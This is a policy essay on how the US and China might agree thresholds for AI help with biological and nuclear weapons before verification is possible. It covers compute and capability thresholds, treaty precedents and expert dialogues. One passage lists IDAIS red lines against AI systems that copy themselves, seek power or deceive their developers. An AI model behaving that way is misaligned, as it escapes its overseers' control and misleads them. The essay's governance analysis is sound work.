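# Agreeing AI capability thresholds for biological and nuclear misuse before verification is possible

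## What a capability threshold is and why it is hard to check

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers an agreed duty when a model reaches it. Here, the ability is helping someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, already set such thresholds for themselves. It is harder for governments to set shared thresholds because two rivals cannot see what each other's models can do, even when both want to stop AI from helping a terrorist group or another state build such a weapon.

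The United States and China are in roughly that position. In September 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account that Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. In November the US Treasury Secretary described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Exchanging testing practices is useful, but it does not tell either government how the other's models performed. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks also give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.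 Beijing has good reason to suspect this, which may make candour harder.

### The basic terms

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the version of its policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and then deploy it. The company then had to strengthen its safeguards.

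A red line is a limit that no model may cross, whatever precautions its developer takes. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Anthropic's capability threshold covers similar subject matter, but a developer that reaches it may continue with better safeguards, whereas one that reaches the red line must stop. Campaigners have since taken up the idea, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026.

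A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, which serves as a proxy for the model's ability. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats both numbers as proxies. This is fair, since neither refers to weapons or to any other particular use.

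Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 20 of 100 novices finish a harmless laboratory exercise using a search engine, and 30 of another 100 finish it using a search engine and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. The comparison matters because a model adds little to the danger when it gives an impressive answer that the person could also have found in a library.

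The term "capability threshold" has no settled meaning. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined it as a level of ability together with the precautions adequate for it. They warned that other people use the term for the ability alone and treat the precautions as a response to crossing the threshold. Negotiators who overlook this difference could agree to the same text but interpret it differently.

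### What a threshold needs

A threshold that anyone can apply has three parts: a description of the ability, a way to tell whether a model has it, and a duty that applies if it does. Anthropic's example had a description (significant help to people with basic training) and a duty (stronger safeguards). Together these make an if-then commitment, a promise to take a named precaution if a named capability appears.

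The middle part was weak because it did not specify how much help counts as "significant" or which result on which test would show it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company's thresholds a score of 25% for quantitative definition and recommended tying them to the tests the company runs. Other companies' thresholds have the same problem. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI risk, and 16 developers signed safety commitments that led companies to publish their own thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the definitions remain largely qualitative. A company can tolerate some vagueness because its own staff decide what the words mean, but two governments that distrust each other have no shared staff to do this.

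A compute threshold is easier to check than a capability threshold, because telling whether a training run has passed 10²⁵ operations is basically arithmetic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper on military systems, recommends compute for this reason, as a measure that regulators can quantify and verify while precise definitions of capability remain elusive. But the number measures only the computation used to train a model and doesn't show what the model can do. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to danger over time.

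Counting operations also cannot settle where to put the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. Their outright bans on training start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is at the cautious end. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the strict limit a little below the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not think today's frontier models are dangerous yet in the sense it has in mind, but it chose a limit far below them as a judgement about safety margins.

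For weapons, then, a capability threshold describes the danger better, but a compute threshold is easier to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues similarly in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds are linked more directly to hazards, though they can miss how people will use a system after its release. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts widely agreed that compute should not by itself determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, and just as strongly that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate.

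### Counting missiles and judging models

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the party is keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, does both. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor explains in *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* that the agency gathers declarations from states, data from its own visits and inspections, and other information, then draws a conclusion about whether a state is keeping its nuclear material out of weapons. To gather this information, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 activities in the field at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Other governments want the conclusion because the data alone would not reassure them.

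This routine works well for a limit on missiles. Negotiators agree on what counts as a missile, each side declares how many it has, and the other side checks the declaration using satellites and inspectors. A missile is in one place at a time, is hard to build in secret, and takes a while to move. Any missile over the limit is a violation, no matter who commands it.

A model's ability cannot be counted. The model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy, and reading the file does not reveal what the model can do. Finding out requires an evaluation, which is a test or study of the model's abilities. The result depends partly on how hard the testers tried, which tools and documents they gave the model, and how skilled its user was. A high score is decent evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean either that it cannot do the task or that the testers failed to get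 the best out of it, and an outsider will struggle to tell which. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the threat depends far less on the model than on its user, the information it can access and the decisions people let it shape. If this is right, even a perfect test of the model would not fully show how serious the threat is.

Checking a threshold also requires access to the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an American laboratory can test a Chinese one without asking. This covers a good deal, since Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But outsiders cannot do this with models that developers in either country keep in-house, which may well include their newest and strongest. AI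 is also dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and weapons purposes, so a model's skill at biology does not prove anything about its owner's intentions.

Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement with the most support, averaging 1.56, was that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds, though they cannot yet do so.

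### The two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden germs. It covers any agent or toxin whose kind or amount cannot be justified by medical, protective or other peaceful uses, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty has 189 parties, by UNODA's count, and no verification system. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

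The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* names the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom as the nuclear-weapon states. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without nuclear weapons make them. All the other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check this promise by tracking their nuclear material. Article III, in the text published as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires only the members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections.

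Both treaties already forbid governments to help others get these weapons, so an agreement on AI could build on that principle. The treaties offer much less help with checking compliance. The BWC has no inspectors. The NPT's inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and the treaty does not require either the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are, to admit them.

### Who would have to agree

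AI companies, governments and weapons experts would all have to take part, and each lacks something the others have. This is the premise of an effort that Shaw and colleagues began in April 2026 with a meeting of more than 100 specialists at Asilomar, California.

Companies know how their models scored, how much computing went into them and what safeguards they have, including for models that nobody outside the company has used. They know less about the obstacles a would-be attacker would still face in producing a working weapon. Some firms have begun to hire people with this expertise, but Shaw and colleagues say that few qualified people are available. They add that many firms do not yet regard restraint in nuclear and biological matters as their responsibility.

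Governments have intelligence on who is seeking biological or nuclear weapons, and some keep secret records of their own past programmes. Only governments can make a promise that binds a country. But they depend largely on what companies choose, or are legally required, to show them about the models. Weapons experts, such as national laboratory scientists and former inspectors, can judge whether a model's good test result would make any difference in practice. Many of them have probably never worked closely with a frontier model, and secrecy laws limit what some may say, especially to foreigners.

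The experts in the survey firmly rejected thresholds set only by companies (an average of −1.43), leaned against thresholds set only by governments (−0.42) and favoured panels that include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Respondents outside the private sector clearly agreed that a developer should notify an independent public body when its model exceeds a capability threshold (1.33), while those inside it were lukewarm (0.5). About two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, so the survey is a poor guide to what the Chinese government would accept.

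### The order of the work

Agreeing a threshold takes several steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Experts from rival countries usually have to meet before their governments negotiate. They often do so in a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks that their governments often know about. The participants then have to choose which weapon, user and kind of help to cover, word the threshold, and decide what evidence would show that a model has reached it. Once they have done this, they can consider what nobody will be able to monitor and what they might check instead. States have agreed limits before they could verify compliance, with mixed results, and those cases are a guide to what problems a new agreement could survive.

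The next step is to get governments to commit. They may prefer to start with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifying each other or exchanging information, that reduce suspicion without proving compliance. After that, someone has to act when a model crosses the threshold, and revise the threshold as models and tests change. Governments could do some of this now, but other parts must wait until they can verify what their rivals have built.

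## Bringing experts together before governments negotiate

Officials who negotiate a capability threshold need terms that both sides understand the same way, some agreement on what counts as evidence, and a draft to argue over. They rarely have time to prepare these themselves. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in unofficial talks with China, says that people in government rely on outside experts because they cannot spend a hundred hours on a dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question.

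Political scientists call a network of such experts an epistemic community. As Adler explains in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), its members are recognised for their knowledge of their field. They share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to pursue. For AI thresholds, the shared standards of evidence probably matter most, because experts who accept the same test can agree that a model has passed it even if they disagree about almost everything else.

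Adler studied the Americans who worked out the theory of nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. They argued that two hostile states could both be safer if they limited certain weapons. Most senior military officers found the theory odd, but the US government chose it as the basis for negotiations. It spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. The treaty rested on the counterintuitive argument that a missile defence can make both sides less safe, because the other side will build more missiles to get through it. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. The high cost and poor performance of missile defences no doubt also helped to change minds in Moscow.

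In Adler's account, the ideas about arms control came from a national group of experts, and their own government adopted them before anyone negotiated with Moscow. An AI threshold that scientists draft at an international meeting would likewise need people in both Washington and Beijing to argue for it at home. The experts Adler describes also disagreed a good deal. They belonged to several factions with common opponents, and some scientists who preferred disarmament backed arms control as a temporary measure. Similarly, AI experts don't have to settle whether AI could wipe out humanity before they agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

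### Four earlier attempts

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The year before, a group of leading researchers had asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and they had done so. The participants at Asilomar concluded that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments should not go ahead yet. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

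This was close to an if-then commitment, and biologists agreed to it quickly, partly because the people in the room ran the experiments themselves and a single agency funded much of the American research. The meeting took place a month before the BWC came into force, but the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The scientists were trying to prevent accidents among colleagues who wanted to be careful, so Asilomar is a weaker precedent for rival governments that suspect each other of cheating.

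The Pugwash conferences included scientists from rival countries from the start. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. A couple of dozen met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the meetings continued for decades. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits them with influence on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. It is hard to say how much any of these treaties owed to Pugwash, since governments had their own reasons to sign them. But the meetings clearly let Soviet and Western scientists hear each other's arguments year after year without committing their governments to anything.

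Governments sent the scientists to the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts. From 1 July to 21 August, delegations from four Western and four Eastern countries discussed how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by a CIA official, Scoville, is the fullest account used here. The Soviet side spent the first two days trying to get the West to agree in advance that testing should stop if the conference succeeded. The Western side insisted on a purely technical meeting and eventually got one, at least formally.

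Much of the work was scientific. When the Soviet delegation presented theoretical estimates of how far away listening posts could detect an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations from actual tests. They showed that the practical ranges were much shorter, and the Soviet delegation accepted their version with small changes. The two sides also agreed on which detection methods to use and what equipment each post would need.

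The experts settled the size of the network partly by bargaining. The first Western design, meant to detect underground explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT), needed about 650 stations. The Soviet Union proposed 100. The Western delegation then suggested designing for five kilotons instead, which would take 160 to 170 land stations by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviet side accepted the Western figure, and the experts added about ten ships. The experts chose the five-kiloton level because a network for one kiloton would have been enormous, not because they had found that smaller tests were harmless. People who write AI thresholds will be similarly tempted to set the limit at a level their tests can measure.

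The report quickly gained more authority than its evidence justified. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* told newspaper readers that the scientists had found it technically possible to supervise a test ban. But the scientists had relied on a single American test in 1957 for their data on underground explosions. When the United States ran more underground tests in October 1958, the signals were about 60% as strong as expected, and the main method of telling earthquakes from explosions proved less reliable. American seismologists concluded that the conference's statements about five-kiloton explosions applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

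The memorandum records that American officials met on 30 December 1958 to decide what to do about this unwelcome news. Formal treaty talks had already begun, and the Soviet negotiators seemed to regard the experts' report as final. The American ambassador to the talks expected them to be suspicious at first of any attempt to reopen it. The officials decided to show the Soviet delegation the data before publishing it, even though the story might leak to the press first. A week later the Panel on Seismic Improvement, set up by the White House's science advisers, met to look for ways to repair the system without adding more staffed posts.

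The repair came too late for the 1963 treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The scientists at Geneva had used the evidence available to them, but a reader of their conclusions could not easily tell which numbers rested on hundreds of observations and which on one test. A report on AI thresholds should show how much evidence supports each number and what new evidence would be reason to reconsider it. Otherwise, the first time one side finds unwelcome evidence, the other will suspect a trick.

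The Group of Scientific Experts took a slower route. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976 to work out how countries could share seismic data, the recordings of tremors that help reveal underground tests. Governments nominated its members, but the group left diplomats to decide whether to ban testing. It designed a system on paper and then tried it out. Participating countries exchanged basic measurements in 1984 and full recordings in 1991, and in 1995 they began a continuous trial with a data centre near Washington.

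Countries could therefore argue about results from a working system, whereas in 1958 they had mostly argued about predictions. When they finally negotiated a complete test ban, which opened for signature in 1996, its designers drew heavily on what the group had built. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, and although it still has not entered into force, most of the network is operating. AI experts could hold similar trials, for instance by having laboratories in several countries run the same harmless evaluation on the same open-weight model and compare their results. They don't have 20 years, however, and if they took as long as the group did to hold its first full trial, in 1984, the models they tested would no longer be in use.

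### The Asilomar Process

The organisers of the April 2026 meeting, who work at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, deliberately held it at the site of the 1975 conference. They want to create a standing forum for AI developers, governments and security experts, which Shaw and colleagues say is missing. They reasonably argue that existing forums are too slow. At the NPT review conference in spring 2026, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft text and still failed to agree on a final document.

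More than 100 people attended the meeting on 8 and 9 April. According to its programme, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), they spent the first morning on how AI had changed the risk that states or terrorists would acquire nuclear or biological weapons. Panels then discussed ways to reduce that risk, including international governance, industry self-regulation and better testing of safeguards. Smaller groups discussed forecasting tools, biological threats and governance. On the second day, participants discussed the danger that AI might help escalate a crisis, then heard views from different regions, saw a demonstration of AI tools and considered proposals for next steps.

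Capability thresholds do not appear anywhere on the programme. Guiding principles do, but on the first day the small groups were to discuss them only if they had time. The conference secretariat wrote the principles up after further deliberation, and Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published them on 18 June. There are seven:

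1. AI must protect human survival, by strengthening the barriers against nuclear and biological weapons and never weakening them.
2. People must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and must be able to review and override what an AI system recommends.
3. The governance of AI must support nonproliferation and strategic stability, including through confidence-building measures and limits on behaviour.
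4. AI developers must help to anticipate risks. They should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
5. Inspectors and analysts who use AI for monitoring and verification must do so responsibly, with people accountable for the conclusions and sensitive information kept safe.
6. Governance must include the whole world, and anyone who restricts access to dangerous capabilities should also try to reduce the reasons for wanting them.
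7. AI must not help anyone spread disinformation about these weapons or attack nuclear and biological facilities.

These principles are sensible, but none of them sets a threshold. The fourth comes closest, since it connects growing risk to stronger oversight. But it doesn't specify a level of ability, a test or a particular duty, so two companies could both endorse it and release very different models.

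The principles also have less backing than the size of the meeting might suggest. Five members of the secretariat adopted them, drawing on the participants' discussions. No participant, government or company voted on the text or signed it. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need for the process to continue, which is much easier to endorse than a limit.

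The organisers acknowledge that the work is unfinished. Shaw and colleagues say it is already time for shared standards and thresholds on nuclear and biological matters. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI developers and outside security experts should decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The next opportunity to do this is in April 2027, when the centre plans to hold a second meeting with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

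That meeting will need a different mix of participants from the one in 2026. The 2026 speakers came from institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Austria and South Korea, and from the United Nations, with one each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None came from a Chinese or Russian institution, and Stanford scholars led the discussions of both countries in a session on international perspectives. The centre's notice of the meeting, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), adds that several foreign ministries took part, without naming them. Shaw and colleagues themselves warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. It would also lack much of the information it needs, because nobody at Stanford can tell the group what a Chinese developer's unreleased model can do.

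### Talks that include Chinese experts

Two other series of talks have had Chinese participants from the beginning. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists and governance experts. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one in October 2023 with the Ditchley Foundation in England, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks so that it could inform talks between governments.

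The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the red line on weapons of mass destruction and four others, which covered AI systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, deceive their developers or carry out serious cyberattacks. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and British government officials. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

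On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account. Enthusiasm is easy to express, but the scientists did get a direct hearing in Beijing, which the Asilomar Process has not yet had.

The Beijing red lines left open how anyone would know that a model was getting close to one. Participants in the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, spent three days on how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In the statement that Gardels reprints, they proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be crossing or approaching a red line. Developers would do only limited testing on models below such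 a level, but for models above it they would have to give their government a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Governments could forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the case.

This is effectively a capability threshold, and Chinese and Western scientists agreed to it together. It has a duty attached and a clear relation to the red line, but no specific levels. The statement gives no figure or test for weapons, and calls for more scientific consensus on the risks and red lines. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, when the group met again in Shanghai in July 2025, it concentrated on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The thresholds for weapons stayed roughly where the Venice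 meeting had left them.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a quieter Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the two teams met in neutral countries and continued through the pandemic and a change of US president. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that the teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026 and that each side had published three reports on terminology. The subjects included biological risks and confidence-building measures.

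The glossaries the teams produced over seven years are useful because even English-speaking experts use "capability threshold" in two different senses, and translation can cause more misunderstandings. The teams also agreed to stress human control over nuclear decisions, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Nobody can show that the experts caused this, but it is the kind of result such meetings aim for.

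MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say that the dialogue also helped prepare the first official US-China meeting on AI, in May 2024. If it did, the preparation was not enough. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, told Edelman that the meeting was "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Even when experts have spent years clarifying a subject, officials still have to agree on what they will discuss.

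In 2026 Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of four essays by members of both delegations on terrorists, criminals and other groups outside government. Each essay is signed separately, so the collection shows where the authors' views overlap but is not an agreed text. Kyle Chan, an American, proposes common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on the information they give users about biology and chemistry. Without them, he argues, a malicious group could pick whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. He also wants the two countries to share information about attempted misuse and set up a hotline for emergencies.

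Both Chinese authors broadly support him. Qi Haotian suggests starting small, with each country adopting similar basic safeguards in parallel, regulators and researchers holding exchanges, and Track II participants discussing scenarios together. He insists the measures must not hold back legitimate development, especially in poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng wants a minimal consensus on safety standards and red lines for the most dangerous uses, but thinks a deal between two countries would not be enough because AI spreads too easily. The other American, Michael O'Hanlon, likes the proposals but doubts they will work unless the great powers stop aiming advanced technology at each other.

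The overlap is bigger than one might expect from two rivals. All four want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and Zheng says the aim is not to constrain either country's AI development. That makes thresholds for terrorist misuse a better place to start than limits on what the two governments do themselves. But the essays, like the Asilomar Principles and the Venice statement, do not specify what level of capability is too dangerous.

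### Who should be in the room

Earlier cases suggest two risks in choosing whom to invite to future meetings. A like-minded group can finish a text quickly but then find that the countries it left out see no reason to accept it, which is the main danger for the Asilomar Process. A group of 100 tends to agree only on principles too broad to bind anyone. A sensible compromise would be a drafting group of about 20, with Chinese and American members who know both biology and AI, and a wider circle of countries that comments on the drafts. The members should include people whom their own governments consult, since Adler's experts succeeded largely because the US government listened to them.

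Deciding what to keep secret is harder for weapons than for most subjects. Participants speak more freely in private, and Edelman values Track II talks because governments can deny any connection with the results. Some material on biological and nuclear weapons should stay within the group, and some should not be shared with foreign experts at all. But a closed group can talk itself into conclusions that outsiders would have questioned, and a suspicious rival will not be convinced by a threshold it cannot examine. The group could keep its discussions and any sensitive evidence private, and publish the wording of the threshold, the general type of evidence behind it, and how confident the members are. The 1958 experts published their conclusions, but a clearer warning about the single underground test would have helped their readers.

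If no officials are involved in an expert meeting, the resulting text may not reach anyone with the power to use it, but if officials are in charge, the scientists may have to wait for orders. Scoville describes how, for several weeks in 1958, the Soviet delegation held up agreement on using aircraft to collect air samples, apparently because it needed instructions from Moscow. The delegation's stated objection was technical, but he thought it was really worried about spying. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, recommended inviting people from defence and foreign ministries as observers. Observers can tell the experts when their governments would reject an idea, and nobody has to treat their silence as consent.

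AI companies are the most difficult participants to include. The scientists of 1958 could discuss explosions that their governments had measured, whereas AI companies hold most of the test results needed for a threshold, and nobody could apply a threshold set without them. But the companies also sell the models, and Herzog and colleagues observe that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable products. A company may favour a threshold that its rival's model will cross first, or one so high that no model will cross it for years. Companies should therefore provide evidence and answer questions, while people with no stake in the product set the threshold. Chinese companies should also be invited, or the American firms will reasonably complain that only they are disclosing information.

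### Whether experts turn negotiations into seminars

James Lewis objects to this approach in a commentary for CEPA, a Washington policy institute. He argues that private-sector leaders should not take part in negotiations as equals of states, and that non-governmental participation "risks turning negotiations into seminars". He also argues that each extra participant makes agreement harder to reach.

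He is right about negotiations. A professor or a chief executive cannot commit a country to anything, and is not responsible for what happens if the other side cheats. When governments trade concessions, including more people mostly gives each government more excuses for delay. The organisers of expert meetings should leave the bargaining to officials.

But setting a threshold has to start with a seminar. Lewis says that people do not yet understand AI well enough to set thresholds that will last, and officials will not gain that understanding by bargaining. Somebody has to compare test results, find out why two laboratories disagree, and notice when a term means different things in English and Chinese. The Group of Scientific Experts did this kind of work for years before there was a treaty to negotiate, and it helped the eventual negotiators. The 1958 conference better illustrates Lewis's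 fear, although every delegation there represented a government. It went wrong partly because the scientists were bargaining over the size of a network while they were still finding out what the instruments could do.

A version of his complaint still applies to the current talks. Experts who enjoy each other's company can go on meeting every year and publishing statements of concern indefinitely. After 14 rounds at Brookings and Tsinghua, four meetings of IDAIS and one at Asilomar, governments have glossaries, red lines and principles, but no draft threshold for biological or nuclear misuse that they could adopt, amend or reject. The experts need a specific task and a deadline. The second Asilomar meeting could, for example, ask a small group with Chinese and American members to write one threshold for one kind of biological misuse, attach the evidence it would require, and send the result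 to named officials in both capitals. The officials might well reject it, but they would have to explain which part they could not accept.

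## Choosing which weapon, which user and which kind of help to cover

AI companies often use one threshold wording for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft each did so in May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Experts drafting a threshold for rival governments should not copy them, because AI removes different obstacles for different weapons and users. They have to settle which users they are worried about, and what those users could do without AI, before they argue about wording.

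### Materials and knowledge

The biggest obstacle to getting a nuclear weapon is usually the material. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the scientists who built the first bomb knew its physics would not stay secret. But only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for a weapon's core, so governments have mostly tried to control the material. The IAEA, whose inspectors track this material, can define in advance how much of it is significant. Shaw and colleagues list precision manufacturing, testing and delivery systems as further obstacles. A model that gives good advice cannot supply any of these.

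Biological weapons are hard to build mainly because of the knowledge and skill involved. Hospitals, universities and companies everywhere work with living organisms for legitimate reasons, so inspectors would have no short list of rare materials to count. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) that most attempts by groups outside government failed because the work was too complex. Some of the skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and seldom write it down. A model that could replace some of that practice would directly reduce the main obstacle to building these weapons.

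Nuclear and biological weapons differ only in degree here. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough for a biological weapon either, since the person would still need a laboratory and materials. But the difference still justifies separate texts. Someone who gets a lot of help from a model with a nuclear weapon still needs material that governments guard. The safeguards are weaker in biology, because companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers but much of this screening is voluntary. The duty in a biological threshold should therefore probably apply at a lower level of help.

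### Three users and what each one lacks

A novice has little or no training in the relevant science. A trained specialist has an advanced degree or years of practice, and may work alone or in a small group. A state programme has teams of specialists, money, facilities and often secrecy laws. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only that it is important to measure uplift for people with little skill. Several member companies also have thresholds for experts or for state programmes with moderate resources.

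These users need different kinds of help. A model that explains things patiently and spots mistakes could help a novice a lot without teaching a specialist anything. A specialised biological design tool could help an expert but baffle everyone else. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* separates two concerns, that AI may lower the barriers to causing harm and that it may increase how much harm is possible. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and George Church from North America, and Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Weiwen Zhang from Chinese institutions. The especially damaging scenario they describe involves a sophisticated user, whom a threshold written only for novices would miss.

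AI can also do some of the work itself. An AI agent carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, often by operating other software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and biological tools together may have abilities that testers miss when they evaluate each one alone. A threshold should therefore cover what a model can do with the tools its user could realistically connect to it. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report that its model is below the threshold while customers use a more capable combination of model and tools.

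### Between extinction and the "bomb in a cave"

Shaw and colleagues argue that most of the nuclear and biological risk from AI may lie between two ideas that get a lot of attention. One is speculation about human extinction, and the other is what they call the "bomb in a cave", in which a terrorist group or technically weak state uses AI to overcome the obstacles to building a weapon. They accept that the second fear is legitimate, especially in biology, but don't want it to define the whole subject. They also worry about technically advanced countries that might seek a bomb, nuclear-armed states that might design more sophisticated warheads, and leaders who might misread a crisis because of AI. A threshold for misuse could help with countries seeking a bomb and perhaps with warhead design, but it would not stop leaders from misreading a crisis.

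Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examine technically advanced countries. They explain that inspectors have long concentrated on the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, because it usually needs large facilities or leaves traces. Turning the material into a weapon is much harder to observe. They count roughly ten advanced NPT members that know how to produce the material but have not built weapons. Such a country already has much of what a terrorist group lacks, so expert advice from a model could matter more to it than to the group.

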